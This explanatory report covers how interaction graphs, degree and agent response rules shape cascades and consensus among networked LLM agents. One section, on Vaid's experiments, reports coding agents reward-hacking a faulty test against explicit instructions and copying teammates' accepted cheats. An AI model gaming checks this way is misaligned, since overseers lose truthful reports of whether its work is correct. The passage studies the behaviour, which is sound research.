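# How network structure shapes cascades and influence in populations of AI agents

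## Agent networks, graph types and measures of position

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as reading text, calling a tool, or writing text or code. When many agents work in the same setting, much of what each one reads comes from other agents, so a claim, habit or mistake can pass from one to the next. Network science describes such a population as a graph, here called the interaction graph. Its nodes are the agents, and an edge joins two agents when one can see what the other produces. The graph's structure affects how far something spreads from the agents that hold it at the start (the seeds), how fast it spreads, and whether the population ends up agreeing. A cascade is a chain of adoptions that begins at a seed.

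### What an edge is

The most literal kind of edge is text in a prompt. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an edge from agent i to agent j as a flow of information in which i's response enters j's context window, the text that j's model reads before it answers, alongside the responses of j's other sources. Under this ordinary scheme, an agent two steps upstream can influence j only through what the agent in between repeats.

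An edge can also carry much less than a full response. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, an agent receives only a summary of its neighbours' answers, for example that 75% of its 10 peers answered the opposite. A drawing of the graph would look the same if each edge carried a page of argument.

In commercial systems, an edge is usually a message route. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual for running several copies of the company's coding agent together, describes two arrangements. Subagents return their results to the agent that called them, which forms a star with the caller at the centre, though named subagents can also message each other. Members of an agent team can message any other member by name, so the possible routes form a complete graph. Each message goes to the recipient's mailbox file, and an agent has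 to write to each recipient separately to reach everyone, so the team may use only a small share of the possible routes.

Shared files create edges even when agents don't address messages to each other. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, each on its own virtual machine, that exchanged work through a shared code repository and a database of tasks and notes. An edge forms when one agent reads an entry that another wrote, and a single entry can reach every agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to several current products that work in one of these ways, including through messages between sessions and Slack channels that agents share with a human team.

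On social platforms for agents, the natural edge is a follow link or a reply, but both are only proxies for reading. A reply shows that one agent read another, but agents also read without replying, and a follow link shows only that posts could arrive. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates an exposure graph, which records who has received whose messages, from a realized-influence graph, which records whose messages influenced whom. Every edge in the influence graph also appears in the exposure graph. The paper's model multiplies a reader's exposure to each source by that source's standing in the network, raises the product to the power 1/β, and rescales so that each reader's weights sum to one. When β is small, nearly all the weight falls on one source, even for a reader with fifty.

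Direction matters because one agent often reads another without being read in return. In this report, an arrow from A to B means that B sees what A produces, so claims travel in the direction of the arrows. An agent's out-degree is its number of readers, and its in-degree is its number of sources. Without direction, a star whose centre only reads the other agents is identical to one whose centre is only read by them, even though the centre influences nobody in the first and can influence everybody in the second.

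One-sided links are common among real agents. On Chirper, a social network for AI agents, 42.8% of follow links run both ways, according to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026). In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that just 19.7% of replies on Moltbook, a Reddit-like platform where only agents post, had a counterpart in the other direction. Holtz and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), which covers the same platform, both draw the arrow from the replier to the author, opposite to the direction of influence. A high in-degree in those two papers therefore means many readers, whereas under the convention above it would mean many sources.

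### Recipes for graphs

Designers of small agent systems mostly choose from a few structures. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) follows a common division into layered, centralized and decentralized structures and shared message pools. *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies the well-known frameworks MetaGPT and ChatDev, which pass software work down a line of roles, as chains, and AutoGen, in which a central agent assigns tasks, as a star.

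A complete graph links every pair of agents, which takes n(n − 1)/2 edges, or 499,500 for 1,000 agents. A star links one central agent to all the others and has no other edges, so any two outer agents are two steps apart. A chain links each agent to the next, so the ends of a 1,000-agent chain are 999 steps apart. Papers do not always use these names this way. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses "chain" for a graph in which each agent sees the answers of all the agents before it. With 15 agents, that graph has 105 edges instead of 14, and the first answer reaches the last agent directly.

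Networks for larger populations are usually generated at random. *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (Erdős and Rényi, 1960) studies graphs with n nodes and a fixed number of edges, where every placement of the edges is equally likely. Most later work uses a close variant, also called Erdős–Rényi, that links each pair of nodes independently with the same probability p. The mean degree (the average number of neighbours) is then p(n − 1), and individual degrees stay near that average. In a random regular graph, every agent has exactly k neighbours, chosen at random.

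Neither method produces the tight local groups that are typical of social life. In *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* (1998), Watts and Strogatz started from the opposite extreme, a ring lattice in which each node links to its k nearest neighbours on a circle. They then moved the far end of each edge, with probability p, to a node picked at random. Raising p from 0 to 1 turns the intact lattice into an almost entirely random graph. Distances across the whole graph drop steeply after a few rewirings, because each long shortcut connects two nodes and brings their neighbourhoods closer together. The local groups barely change, so an agent that sees only its own neighbours would hardly notice the difference.

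All of these graphs lack nodes with very many neighbours. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), obtained such nodes by letting the graph grow from a handful of nodes. Each new node adds m edges, and the chance that an edge links to node i is i's degree divided by the sum of all degrees. This rule is called preferential attachment. Early nodes have more time to collect links, and the links they have make them gain new ones faster. A node that joined at step tᵢ has on average m√(t/tᵢ) links at step t, so the share of nodes with degree k falls off as 1/k³. Graphs whose degrees follow a power law like this are called scale-free. Barabási and Albert also tested growth and preferential attachment separately. The large degrees disappeared when they removed preferential attachment. When they removed growth instead, the graph kept gaining links until every node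 was connected to every other.

No agent on a real platform knows everyone's degree, but Vazquez (2026), in *Local network growth*, argues that preferential attachment doesn't require this. It can result from a purely local rule, in which each newcomer picks a node at random, steps to one of its neighbours and links there. Well-connected nodes are the neighbours of many others, so newcomers reach and link to them more often.

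### Fixing the degrees and shuffling the rest

The configuration model generates a random graph in which each node has a preset degree, or number of neighbours. Each node starts with that many loose edge-ends, called stubs. The model then joins stubs in pairs at random, rejecting any pair that would link a node to itself or repeat an existing edge. A random regular graph is the special case in which all nodes have the same degree.

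In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) build their uneven networks by drawing degrees from a power law with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of √n, so no agent in a network of 10,000 has more than 100 neighbours. An exponent of 2.5 gives a graph with pronounced hubs (agents with far more neighbours than most), and an exponent of 5 gives a nearly even one. The lower exponent also makes the graph denser, with a mean degree of 8.64 rather than 4.76. A difference in behaviour between the two graphs could therefore come from the hubs or from the extra edges, and telling which requires a separate test of density.

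The same procedure supplies a baseline for networks that nobody designed. Researchers can shuffle the links while keeping every agent's observed degree, then see which features remain. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) uses this comparison to test whether the platform's communities are more cohesive than the degrees alone would produce. The comparison also shows why "scale-free" is an incomplete description of a graph. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), Barabási–Albert graphs differ significantly from random graphs with a power-law degree distribution, because growth affects which nodes link to each other.

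### Measuring a graph and a position in it

The degree distribution gives the share of nodes with each number of neighbours. Distributions with the same mean can differ widely. In Holtz's reply graph, agents receive replies from a mean of 11.7 agents and a median of 6. They also reply to a mean of 11.7 agents, because each edge counts once in both totals, but the median is 1.

Path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs that have a route. Clustering is the fraction of possible links among a node's neighbours that exist. In a ring lattice where each node has four neighbours, 3 of the 6 possible links among those neighbours exist, so clustering is 0.5. The two ways to average clustering over a graph can give very different results. The mean local version counts every node equally, while the global version counts every pair of neighbours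 equally, so hubs dominate it. Moltbook's mean local clustering is 0.470 and its global clustering is 0.043, so whether its agents appear to form tight groups depends on which average is used.

The remaining two measures describe a single node's position. Betweenness is the fraction of shortest paths between two other nodes that run through the node, summed over all such pairs. Eigenvector centrality gives each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to a well-connected agent counts for more than a link to a poorly connected one. Directed networks require related measures, such as PageRank or Katz–Bonacich centrality. Liu and colleagues use Katz–Bonacich centrality, which adds up exposure along paths of every length, to measure a source's standing.

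A graph of thirteen agents shows how much these measures can differ. It contains two identical groups of six. In each group, an agent H links to the five others, which are also linked in a ring. Another agent, X, connects the groups by linking to one ring member in each, labeled G. All links run both ways.

H has degree 5, G has 4, the other ring members have 3 and X has 2. The betweenness of X is 6 × 6 = 36, because six agents sit on each side of it and every path from one side to the other passes through it. For H, five pairs of ring members in its group are not neighbours, and each pair has two equally short routes, one through H and one along the ring. Each pair therefore adds ½ to the betweenness of H, for a subtotal of 2.5. For the two ring members farthest from G, half of the shortest routes to X and to each of the six agents on the far side also pass through H. That adds 2 × 7 × ½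 = 7, for a total of 9.5.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, the centre of a group | 5 | 9.5 | 1.00 |
| G, the ring member next to X | 4 | 35.5 | 0.81 |
| Ring members beside G | 3 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Ring members farthest from G | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| X, between the groups | 2 | 36 | 0.46 |

H is the hub and X is the bridge. Betweenness ranks X first, while the other two measures rank it last. If H is removed, its group stays connected as a ring, but if X is removed, nothing can pass between the groups it connects. G is almost as much of a bridge as X, which is easy to miss when looking only for the agent in the middle. Betweenness assumes that things travel by shortest paths, but a claim that spreads through every available link need not do so.

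### Four graphs of the same size

The table compares four types of graph, each with 1,000 agents and a mean degree of 4. The small-world graph has 10% of its edges rewired, and each new agent in the scale-free graph adds two edges. The values for the three randomly generated types are approximate averages over many graphs.

| Graph | Path length | Mean local clustering | Largest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
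| Ring lattice | 125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | about 9 | about 0.36 | about 7 |
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | about 5 | 0.004 | about 12 |
| Scale-free (Barabási–Albert) | about 4 | a few hundredths | about 60 |

Most of these numbers can be worked out by hand. On the lattice, the farthest agent is 500 places away and each step covers up to two places, so distances run up to 250 and average about 125. A triangle in the small-world graph survives only if none of its three edges is rewired, which has probability 0.9³, so clustering falls from the lattice's 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36. In the random graph, two neighbours of an agent are no more likely to be linked than any other pair, so clustering equals p, the probability of a link. Its path length is close to ln 1,000 / ln 4, the number of steps needed to reach 1,000 agents if each step multiplies the number reached by four. For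 the scale-free graph, the growth formula gives the oldest agent 2√1,000 ≈ 63 links, though single runs vary widely around that figure.

The table doesn't show that about 18 of the random graph's 1,000 agents have no neighbours, so a cascade there can never reach everyone, whereas in the scale-free graph a path connects every pair of agents. Short paths matter most when one exposure can be enough to make an agent adopt (simple contagion), but clustering may matter more when agents wait until several neighbours have adopted (complex contagion).

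### Size, speed and agreement

Experiments on these graphs measure cascade size, speed and agreement. Cascade size is the share of agents that end up adopting what the seed started with. Speed is the time the process takes to reach a given level, and agreement is the extent to which agents hold the same option at the end. A claim that reaches 30% of a population in two rounds and then stops produces a fast, small cascade. Two rival claims that each spread through a different half of the graph produce two large cascades and leave the population divided.

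Measuring how fast agents reach consensus requires a threshold for agreement and a unit of time. Passaro and colleagues have pairs of agents try to pick the same word, and they declare consensus once the recent success rate passes 0.98. They measure time in population rounds, each made up of as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, and count a run as a failure if it hasn't converged after 100,000 rounds. Failed runs have no convergence time, so averaging over the remaining runs can make a graph seem fast even when its agents often fail to reach consensus.

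The rule for choosing who interacts also affects how many interactions each agent has per round. If each interaction picks a random edge, an agent with k neighbours has on average 2kt/⟨k⟩ interactions in t rounds, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. An agent with ten times the mean number of neighbours therefore has ten times as many interactions as an agent with the mean number. As a result, "faster" can mean either fewer rounds or fewer interactions per agent.

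None of the three outcomes measures whether the population is right. Liu and colleagues point out that a group whose members copy the most visible among them can become confident in a wrong answer. Such a group would still score well on all three outcomes.

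## How an agent responds to what its neighbours do

The interaction graph determines what each agent can see, and the agent's response rule gives its probability of adopting a claim based on the state of its neighbours. Network theorists have mostly had to assume these rules, because nobody can show one person the same situation hundreds of times with a single number changed. Researchers can do that with a language model, and the results so far don't match any of the textbook rules very well.

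### Three response rules

Under independent exposure, each neighbour that has adopted gives the agent a separate chance to adopt. If m neighbours have adopted and each exposure succeeds with probability β, all m exposures fail with probability (1 − β)ᵐ, so the agent adopts with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ. Neighbours that have not adopted do not affect this probability. This is the usual rule for simple contagion, and it comes from models of infectious disease.

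Under a fractional threshold, an agent with k neighbours adopts once the fraction of them that have adopted, m/k, reaches its threshold φ, so each neighbour that holds out makes adoption less likely. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses a rule of this kind to explain how small shocks occasionally set off very large cascades. A threshold can also be a count, such as five adopting neighbours, regardless of how many neighbours the agent has.

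*Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004) showed that independent exposure and count thresholds are special cases of one model. Each contact with an adopter delivers a dose with probability p, and the agent adopts when the doses it remembers from recent contacts add up to its threshold. If one dose is enough, the chance of adopting after m contacts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If every contact delivers a dose and the agent needs five, it has a count threshold of five.

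DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, applies to opinions on a scale instead of yes-or-no adoption. In each round, agent i replaces its opinion with a weighted average:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that agent i places in source j, which may be i itself, and agent i's weights sum to one. Under this rule, each agent shifts its opinion gradually and can shift it back.

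The rules' predictions differ most clearly when the number of adopters changes but their fraction stays the same. The table compares an agent that sees 2 adopters among 10 neighbours with one that sees 20 among 100.

| Rule | 2 of 10 | 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent exposure, β = 0.1 | adopts with probability 0.19 | adopts with probability 0.88 |
| Independent exposure, β = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
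| Fractional threshold, φ = 0.3 | does not adopt | does not adopt |
| Fractional threshold, φ = 0.15 | adopts | adopts |
| Count threshold of 5 | does not adopt | adopts |
| DeGroot, equal weights on all neighbours | opinion becomes 0.2 | opinion becomes 0.2 |

In the last row, adopters have an opinion of 1 and everyone else has an opinion of 0. An agent that starts at 0 and keeps half the weight on its own opinion moves to 0.1 in both cases. The two agents respond alike under a fractional threshold or equal-weight averaging, whatever the parameters.

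### Counts, fractions and degree

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, ran this comparison with mistral:7b, a small open model. They told the agent that it was a social media user trying to maximize engagement, showed it a post, and said that m of the k peers it follows support the post. The agent then answered yes or no to resharing the post. The function f(m, k) is the probability that it answers yes. Baumann and Starnini estimated this function for four political posts, using 200 queries for every combination of m and k at 147 values of k between 1 and 155. This took about two million queries per post. The standard error of each estimate is at most 0.035.

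An agent that sees 2 sharers among 10 contacts shares a post with a probability of at most 0.01. When it sees 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The fraction of sharers is the same in both cases, so an agent's response to its contacts cannot depend on that fraction alone.

A rule based only on how many neighbours share also fails, because the number needed varies with k, the agent's total number of neighbours. For each k, Baumann and Starnini found the threshold fraction of sharing neighbours at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share. Multiplying that fraction by k gives the number needed.

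| Contacts (k) | Threshold fraction, range over four posts | Sharers needed | Sharers needed if the fraction stayed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6–7 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | about 9–15 | 15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | about 12–18 | 46 |

Taking the middle of each range, the third column more than doubles, whereas under a count rule it would be constant. It grows much more slowly than the number of contacts, very roughly as the square root of that number. So a hub needs more of its neighbours to share before it joins in than an ordinary agent does, but they make up a much smaller fraction of its neighbourhood.

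Independent exposure does no better, though seeing why takes an extra step. The formula 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ gives the total chance after m exposures, while f(m, k) is the chance at one decision. In Baumann and Starnini's simulated populations, an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more contact shares, so its total chance of having shared by the time it sees m sharers is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

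If f were a constant β, this would be the independent-exposure formula. But f is close to zero when few contacts have shared and close to one when all have. The result for 2 of 10 limits β to at most 0.01. At that value, twenty exposures would give a total chance of 0.18, which is less than the lowest probability measured for a single decision at 20 of 100.

The repeated chances also mean that f understates how often agents eventually share. An agent with a 20% chance of sharing at each of five successive counts eventually shares in 67% of cases. Baumann and Starnini therefore use the compounded probability when they calculate cascade sizes by formula, while their simulations draw each decision from f.

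It isn't clear whether people respond to degree in the same way. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which users' threshold fractions appeared not to depend on how many contacts they had. They also cite work on Twitter in which highly connected users were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention. In the experiment, an agent's prompt contains only one post, so it has no such competition. A deployed agent with 150 busy sources might behave more like the Twitter users.

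### Few contacts leave more room for the message

The four posts produce similar thresholds at 20 contacts and very different responses at two or three.

| Post | 1 of 2 contacts has shared | 1 of 3 contacts has shared | Threshold fraction at 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of a right to own guns | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| In favour of defunding the police | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| In favour of limiting migration | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
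| In favour of stopping migration | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

An agent with two or three contacts will usually share the gun post after one of them has, so its spread looks like simple contagion. The same agent almost never shares the call to stop migration until a second contact has, and may not even then. Whether a process counts as simple or complex contagion therefore depends on the message and the agent's number of contacts as well as the model. Baumann and Starnini did not test rephrased versions of the posts, so the differences between the posts may come from the wording as much as the politics.

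Other parts of the prompt can move the threshold across almost its whole range. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of their 10 peers had accepted a claim and that the rest had not expressed a view. The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model can't look up and whose plausibility is easy to adjust. Mistral-7B had a 50% chance of accepting a plausible temperature when 2.1 peers had accepted it, a borderline one at 5.2 peers and an implausible one at 9.9 (the fractions come from interpolating between whole numbers of peers).

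The way the prompt described the peers mattered about as much as the claim itself. Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, needed 3 accepting peers before it accepted a plausible forecast if the prompt called them experts, and 9.4 if it called them unreliable. Mistral almost always rejected even plausible forecasts from unreliable peers. Agents with a credulous persona accepted a claim after one peer had, while agents with a hardened persona never accepted it. Telling the model to expect a heat wave or a cold snap also raised the number of accepting peers it needed before it accepted a forecast of an ordinary 22°C.

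In both models, the probability of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve as more peers accept it, which is typical of complex contagion. Part of that shape may come from the standard persona in these experiments, which includes the threshold rule that the agent tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. Baumann and Starnini's prompt contains no such rule, and the probability still rises from near zero to near one, so the general pattern probably doesn't depend on the rule, although the exact thresholds might.

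### Where averaged opinions end up

DeGroot averaging predicts that agents will converge on a weighted average of their starting opinions, with more weight on the more central agents. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* by having 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. A separate model scored each message as for or against the topic.

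The agents usually agreed in the end, and at about the speed the theory predicts from the graph. But the DeGroot forecast of which opinion they would settle on (for, neutral or against) was right only 32% of the time, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. Groups tended to drift against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when a large majority started on the other side.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked for the missing ingredient by fitting several formulas to discussions among 30 agents, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on climate change, vaccines and gun control. The useful addition was a pull towards one opinion b that all agents running the same model share on a given topic:

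x(t + 1) = λ_avg W x(t) + λ₀ x(0) + λ_b b

Here x(t) lists all the agents' opinions, W holds the trust weights, and the three λs sum to one. The middle term anchors agents to their starting opinions. Its fitted weight never exceeded 0.04, while the weight on the shared opinion ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Adding the pull toward the shared opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%, although it did not help for Gemma on climate change.

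A short calculation shows what such a pull does to the influence of the graph. Ignore the tiny anchoring term and subtract b from both sides:

x(t + 1) − b = (1 − λ_b) W (x(t) − b)

Averaging can't push any agent farther from b than the most distant agent already is, so the largest distance shrinks by at least the fraction λ_b in every step. With λ_b = 0.3, less than 3% of that distance remains after ten steps. Every agent ends up at b, whatever the graph and whichever agent is at its centre. The graph still affects how the agents' opinions move toward b and how long they take to get there. This would explain why Yazici and colleagues found that the structure of the graph predicted how fast the agents agreed, but the agents' starting opinions and positions in the graph did not predict what they agreed on.

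How much agents move towards their neighbours also varies widely. Opinions in the fitted formula run from −1 to 1. If all of an agent's neighbours switched from one extreme to the other, the agent's next opinion would shift by 0.34 for Qwen3 on vaccines and by less than 0.01 for Llama 3.1 on gun control. The topic can matter as much as the model. Gemma 3 has one of the largest neighbour weights on gun control, 0.16, and one of the smallest on vaccines, 0.02.

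Anchoring did better in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), where averaging plus a pull towards each agent's starting opinion fitted most of the LLMs, with Mistral Large the poorest fit. The prompts invited agents to take their initial beliefs into account, which may have helped. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Probine and colleagues' agents also received regular reminders of their assigned stance and showed hardly any anchoring.

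### One accepted cheat in a coding team

A count of how many neighbours shared something gives an agent little information. Agents in a coding team see their teammates' actual work, so a single example can be enough to influence them.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer whenever the faulty test's input came up. This is reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents working in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the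 system had accepted or rejected each submission.

In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in that record, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase comes with the first cheat, which is close to simple contagion and quite unlike mistral:7b ignoring 2 sharers out of 10. Later cheats add less than independent exposure would predict. For gpt-5.6-terra, the first cheat raises the cheating rate from 17% to 58%, converting about half of the agents that would otherwise have stayed honest. If each of three cheats independently had that effect, the rate would reach 89%, but only 68% cheated. One possible reason is that the first example already supplies the method, so the others add little information.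 Another is that some problems make cheating much more tempting than others, so the first cheat converts most of the agents that are easy to convert.

The 44% starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna seems to reflect one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

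Agents responded differently to identical code depending on its label. In an experiment with gpt-5.6-luna, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. The rate fell to 68% when Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 went on to cheat, nearly all of them with a rejected label in view. Rejecting a cheat makes agents less likely to adopt it, but it can still spread if the reviewer leaves the code in the shared record.

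Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them code that works. There is some evidence for both. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and the labels affected how many copied, which fits the permission explanation. But when Vaid removed the labels and kept the sentence about acceptance, the number of agents that copied fell only from 81 to 74 out of 84. Many agents copied code that the system had rejected, which permission alone doesn't explain. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced copying.

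Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Some models may not copy a cheat because they can't work out how to, but Claude Opus 5.5 clearly understood the situation, since it identified the fault in the test. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A result for one model on one task is therefore a poor guide to a whole family of models.

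### Thresholds of people and models

On networks that mix people and agents, it matters whether agents need more or less encouragement than people do. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared agents with people using conjoint experiments, in which participants repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features at once. One experiment offered policies for capturing carbon emissions, and the other messaging apps. In both, one feature was the percentage of the participant's friends who already supported the policy or used the app, and participants could choose none of the options.

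The human answers came from an earlier study, which had 277 usable participants for the policies and 284 for the apps. Feng and colleagues gave each of five models the same kinds of choices and the demographic profile of a participant to imitate. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The choices reveal how much a participant values each feature, and from these values the researchers calculated an adoption threshold:

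τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ

U₀ is the value of keeping things as they are, U_A is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the value added as the share of adopting friends goes from none to all. If U₀ exceeds U_A by 1 unit and γ is 2, half of the participant's friends must adopt first. If γ is 4, a quarter is enough. A participant with a threshold of zero or less would adopt without any social support, while no amount of social support would persuade one with a threshold of one or more.

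All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. Human thresholds clustered near both extremes, while the models' thresholds were mostly near zero. Friends' choices also carried more weight for the models than for people, with one exception. In the policy experiment, they accounted for 13.0% of total feature importance for people, 11.8% for GPT-5 mini, and between 24.1% (DeepSeek) and 51.1% (GPT-3.5) for the other four models.

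GPT-5 mini still had a lower threshold than people. Importance is a share of the total, and GPT-5 mini reacted so strongly to cost and timing that friends had a smaller share than they did for people, even though it responded more to each additional friend. Feng and colleagues rechecked two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, after changes to the prompt such as shortening the background text or erasing the memory of earlier answers. The order of people and models stayed the same.

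To test how lower thresholds affect adoption on a network, the researchers placed people and agents at random on 18 friendship networks from American schools and seeded 1% of the nodes. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied support for the policies by 1.14 on average, and use of the apps by 2.22. The agents adopt early, and their adoption counts as social support for the people around them.

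The size of this amplifier effect depends on the simulation's assumption that the same fractional thresholds apply to agents with few friends and agents with many, which Baumann and Starnini give reason to doubt. The experiment could not detect any effect of degree because participants saw only a percentage of friends, never a number. If other models behave like mistral:7b, the assumption makes hubs too hard to persuade relative to other agents. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models were imitating particular people, so the results may apply more to simulated consumers than to agents doing their own work.

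### The same graph with another model or message

Posts can spread very differently over the same network depending on how agents respond to their neighbours. Suppose each agent on a very long ring has two neighbours, and one agent shares a post. Both of its neighbours now see one sharer among their two contacts, and each neighbour that shares exposes the next agent along in the same way. With the probabilities measured for mistral:7b, agents pass on the gun post practically every time. The post about defunding the police spreads to between four and five further agents on average, and the one about limiting migration spreads to between one and two. The call to stop migration spreads to fewer than 0.1 further agents on average, because usually neither neighbour shares it.

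Changing the model can have as large an effect. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the record was enough to make 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheat, but none of the 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5. On the same graph, a cheat that spreads through a whole team of gpt-4.1 agents might not spread to even one neighbour in a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents. An experiment that compares two graphs therefore has to use the same model, message and prompt wording on both, and its result may not hold for other models, messages or wordings.

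## When one seed grows into a large cascade

A single seed sets off a large cascade when each new adopter converts, on average, more than one other agent. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Successive generations of adopters tend to grow when R is above 1, until few agents are left to convert, but if R is below 1 they tend to shrink and the cascade dies out near its seed. R depends on both the response rule and the graph, and it can differ greatly between graphs with the same mean degree.

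### Counting the next adopters

Suppose that an adopter passes the claim to each neighbour with probability β, counted over the whole time it holds the claim. An agent of degree k that has just adopted got the claim from one neighbour, so it has k − 1 left to convert. Agents with many links are also more likely to get the claim in the first place, because more edges lead to them. If p_k is the share of agents with degree k, a random edge of a configuration-model graph leads to an agent of degree k with probability k p_k/⟨k⟩. The average over all degrees is

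R = β Σ k(k − 1) p_k / ⟨k⟩ = β(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, showed that large outbreaks are possible exactly when this quantity exceeds 1. The derivation assumes that the claim doesn't reach the same agent by two routes early on. That holds for large configuration-model graphs, which have very few short loops.

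In a graph where 95% of agents have 3 neighbours and 5% are hubs with 23, the mean degree is 4, but the hubs hold 29% of all edge ends. An edge followed at random therefore has a 29% chance of leading to a hub, which has 22 further neighbours, and a 71% chance of leading to an agent with 2. The average is 7.75 further neighbours, compared with 3 in a regular graph of the same mean degree.

| Graph with mean degree 4 | R | Cascades can grow if β exceeds | Share reached at β = 0.3 | Share reached at β = 0.5 |
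|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular: every agent has 4 neighbours | 3β | 0.33 | close to 0 | 85% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 4β | 0.25 | 31% | 80% |
| 95% have 3 neighbours, 5% have 23 | 7.75β | 0.13 | 39% | 74% |

The last two columns are calculated from Newman's equations for the size of a large cascade in a very large graph. Hubs make it much easier for a cascade to start, but they don't make cascades reach more agents once β is high. At β = 0.5 the order of the three graphs reverses, because most agents in the graph with hubs have only three neighbours, so a cascade is more likely to miss them.

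The same percentages give the chance that a randomly chosen seed starts a large cascade. On the Erdős–Rényi graph with β = 0.3, 69% of seeds fail to start one even though R is 1.2, so a few failed seeds are poor evidence that R is below 1. When R is below 1, the expected number of adopters, including the seed, is 1 + β⟨k⟩/(1 − R). At β = 0.1, this is 1.6 for the regular graph, 1.7 for the Erdős–Rényi graph and 2.8 for the graph with hubs.

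This assumes that a hub passes the claim to each neighbour as readily as any other agent does. An agent that has to write to each recipient separately may not have the time or token budget to do so. Newman analyses the case where the chance per neighbour is proportional to 1/k, so that each adopter would convert the same average number c of neighbours, whatever its degree. R is then c(⟨k⟩ − 1)/⟨k⟩, which is 0.75c for all three graphs in the table, so hubs no longer increase R.

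### The vanishing threshold on scale-free graphs

In a scale-free graph with an exponent of 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the graph gets larger, so the β needed for a cascade to grow shrinks towards zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found this effect in a model where nodes recover and can catch the infection again. They simulated it on Barabási–Albert graphs of up to 8.5 million nodes and found no threshold.

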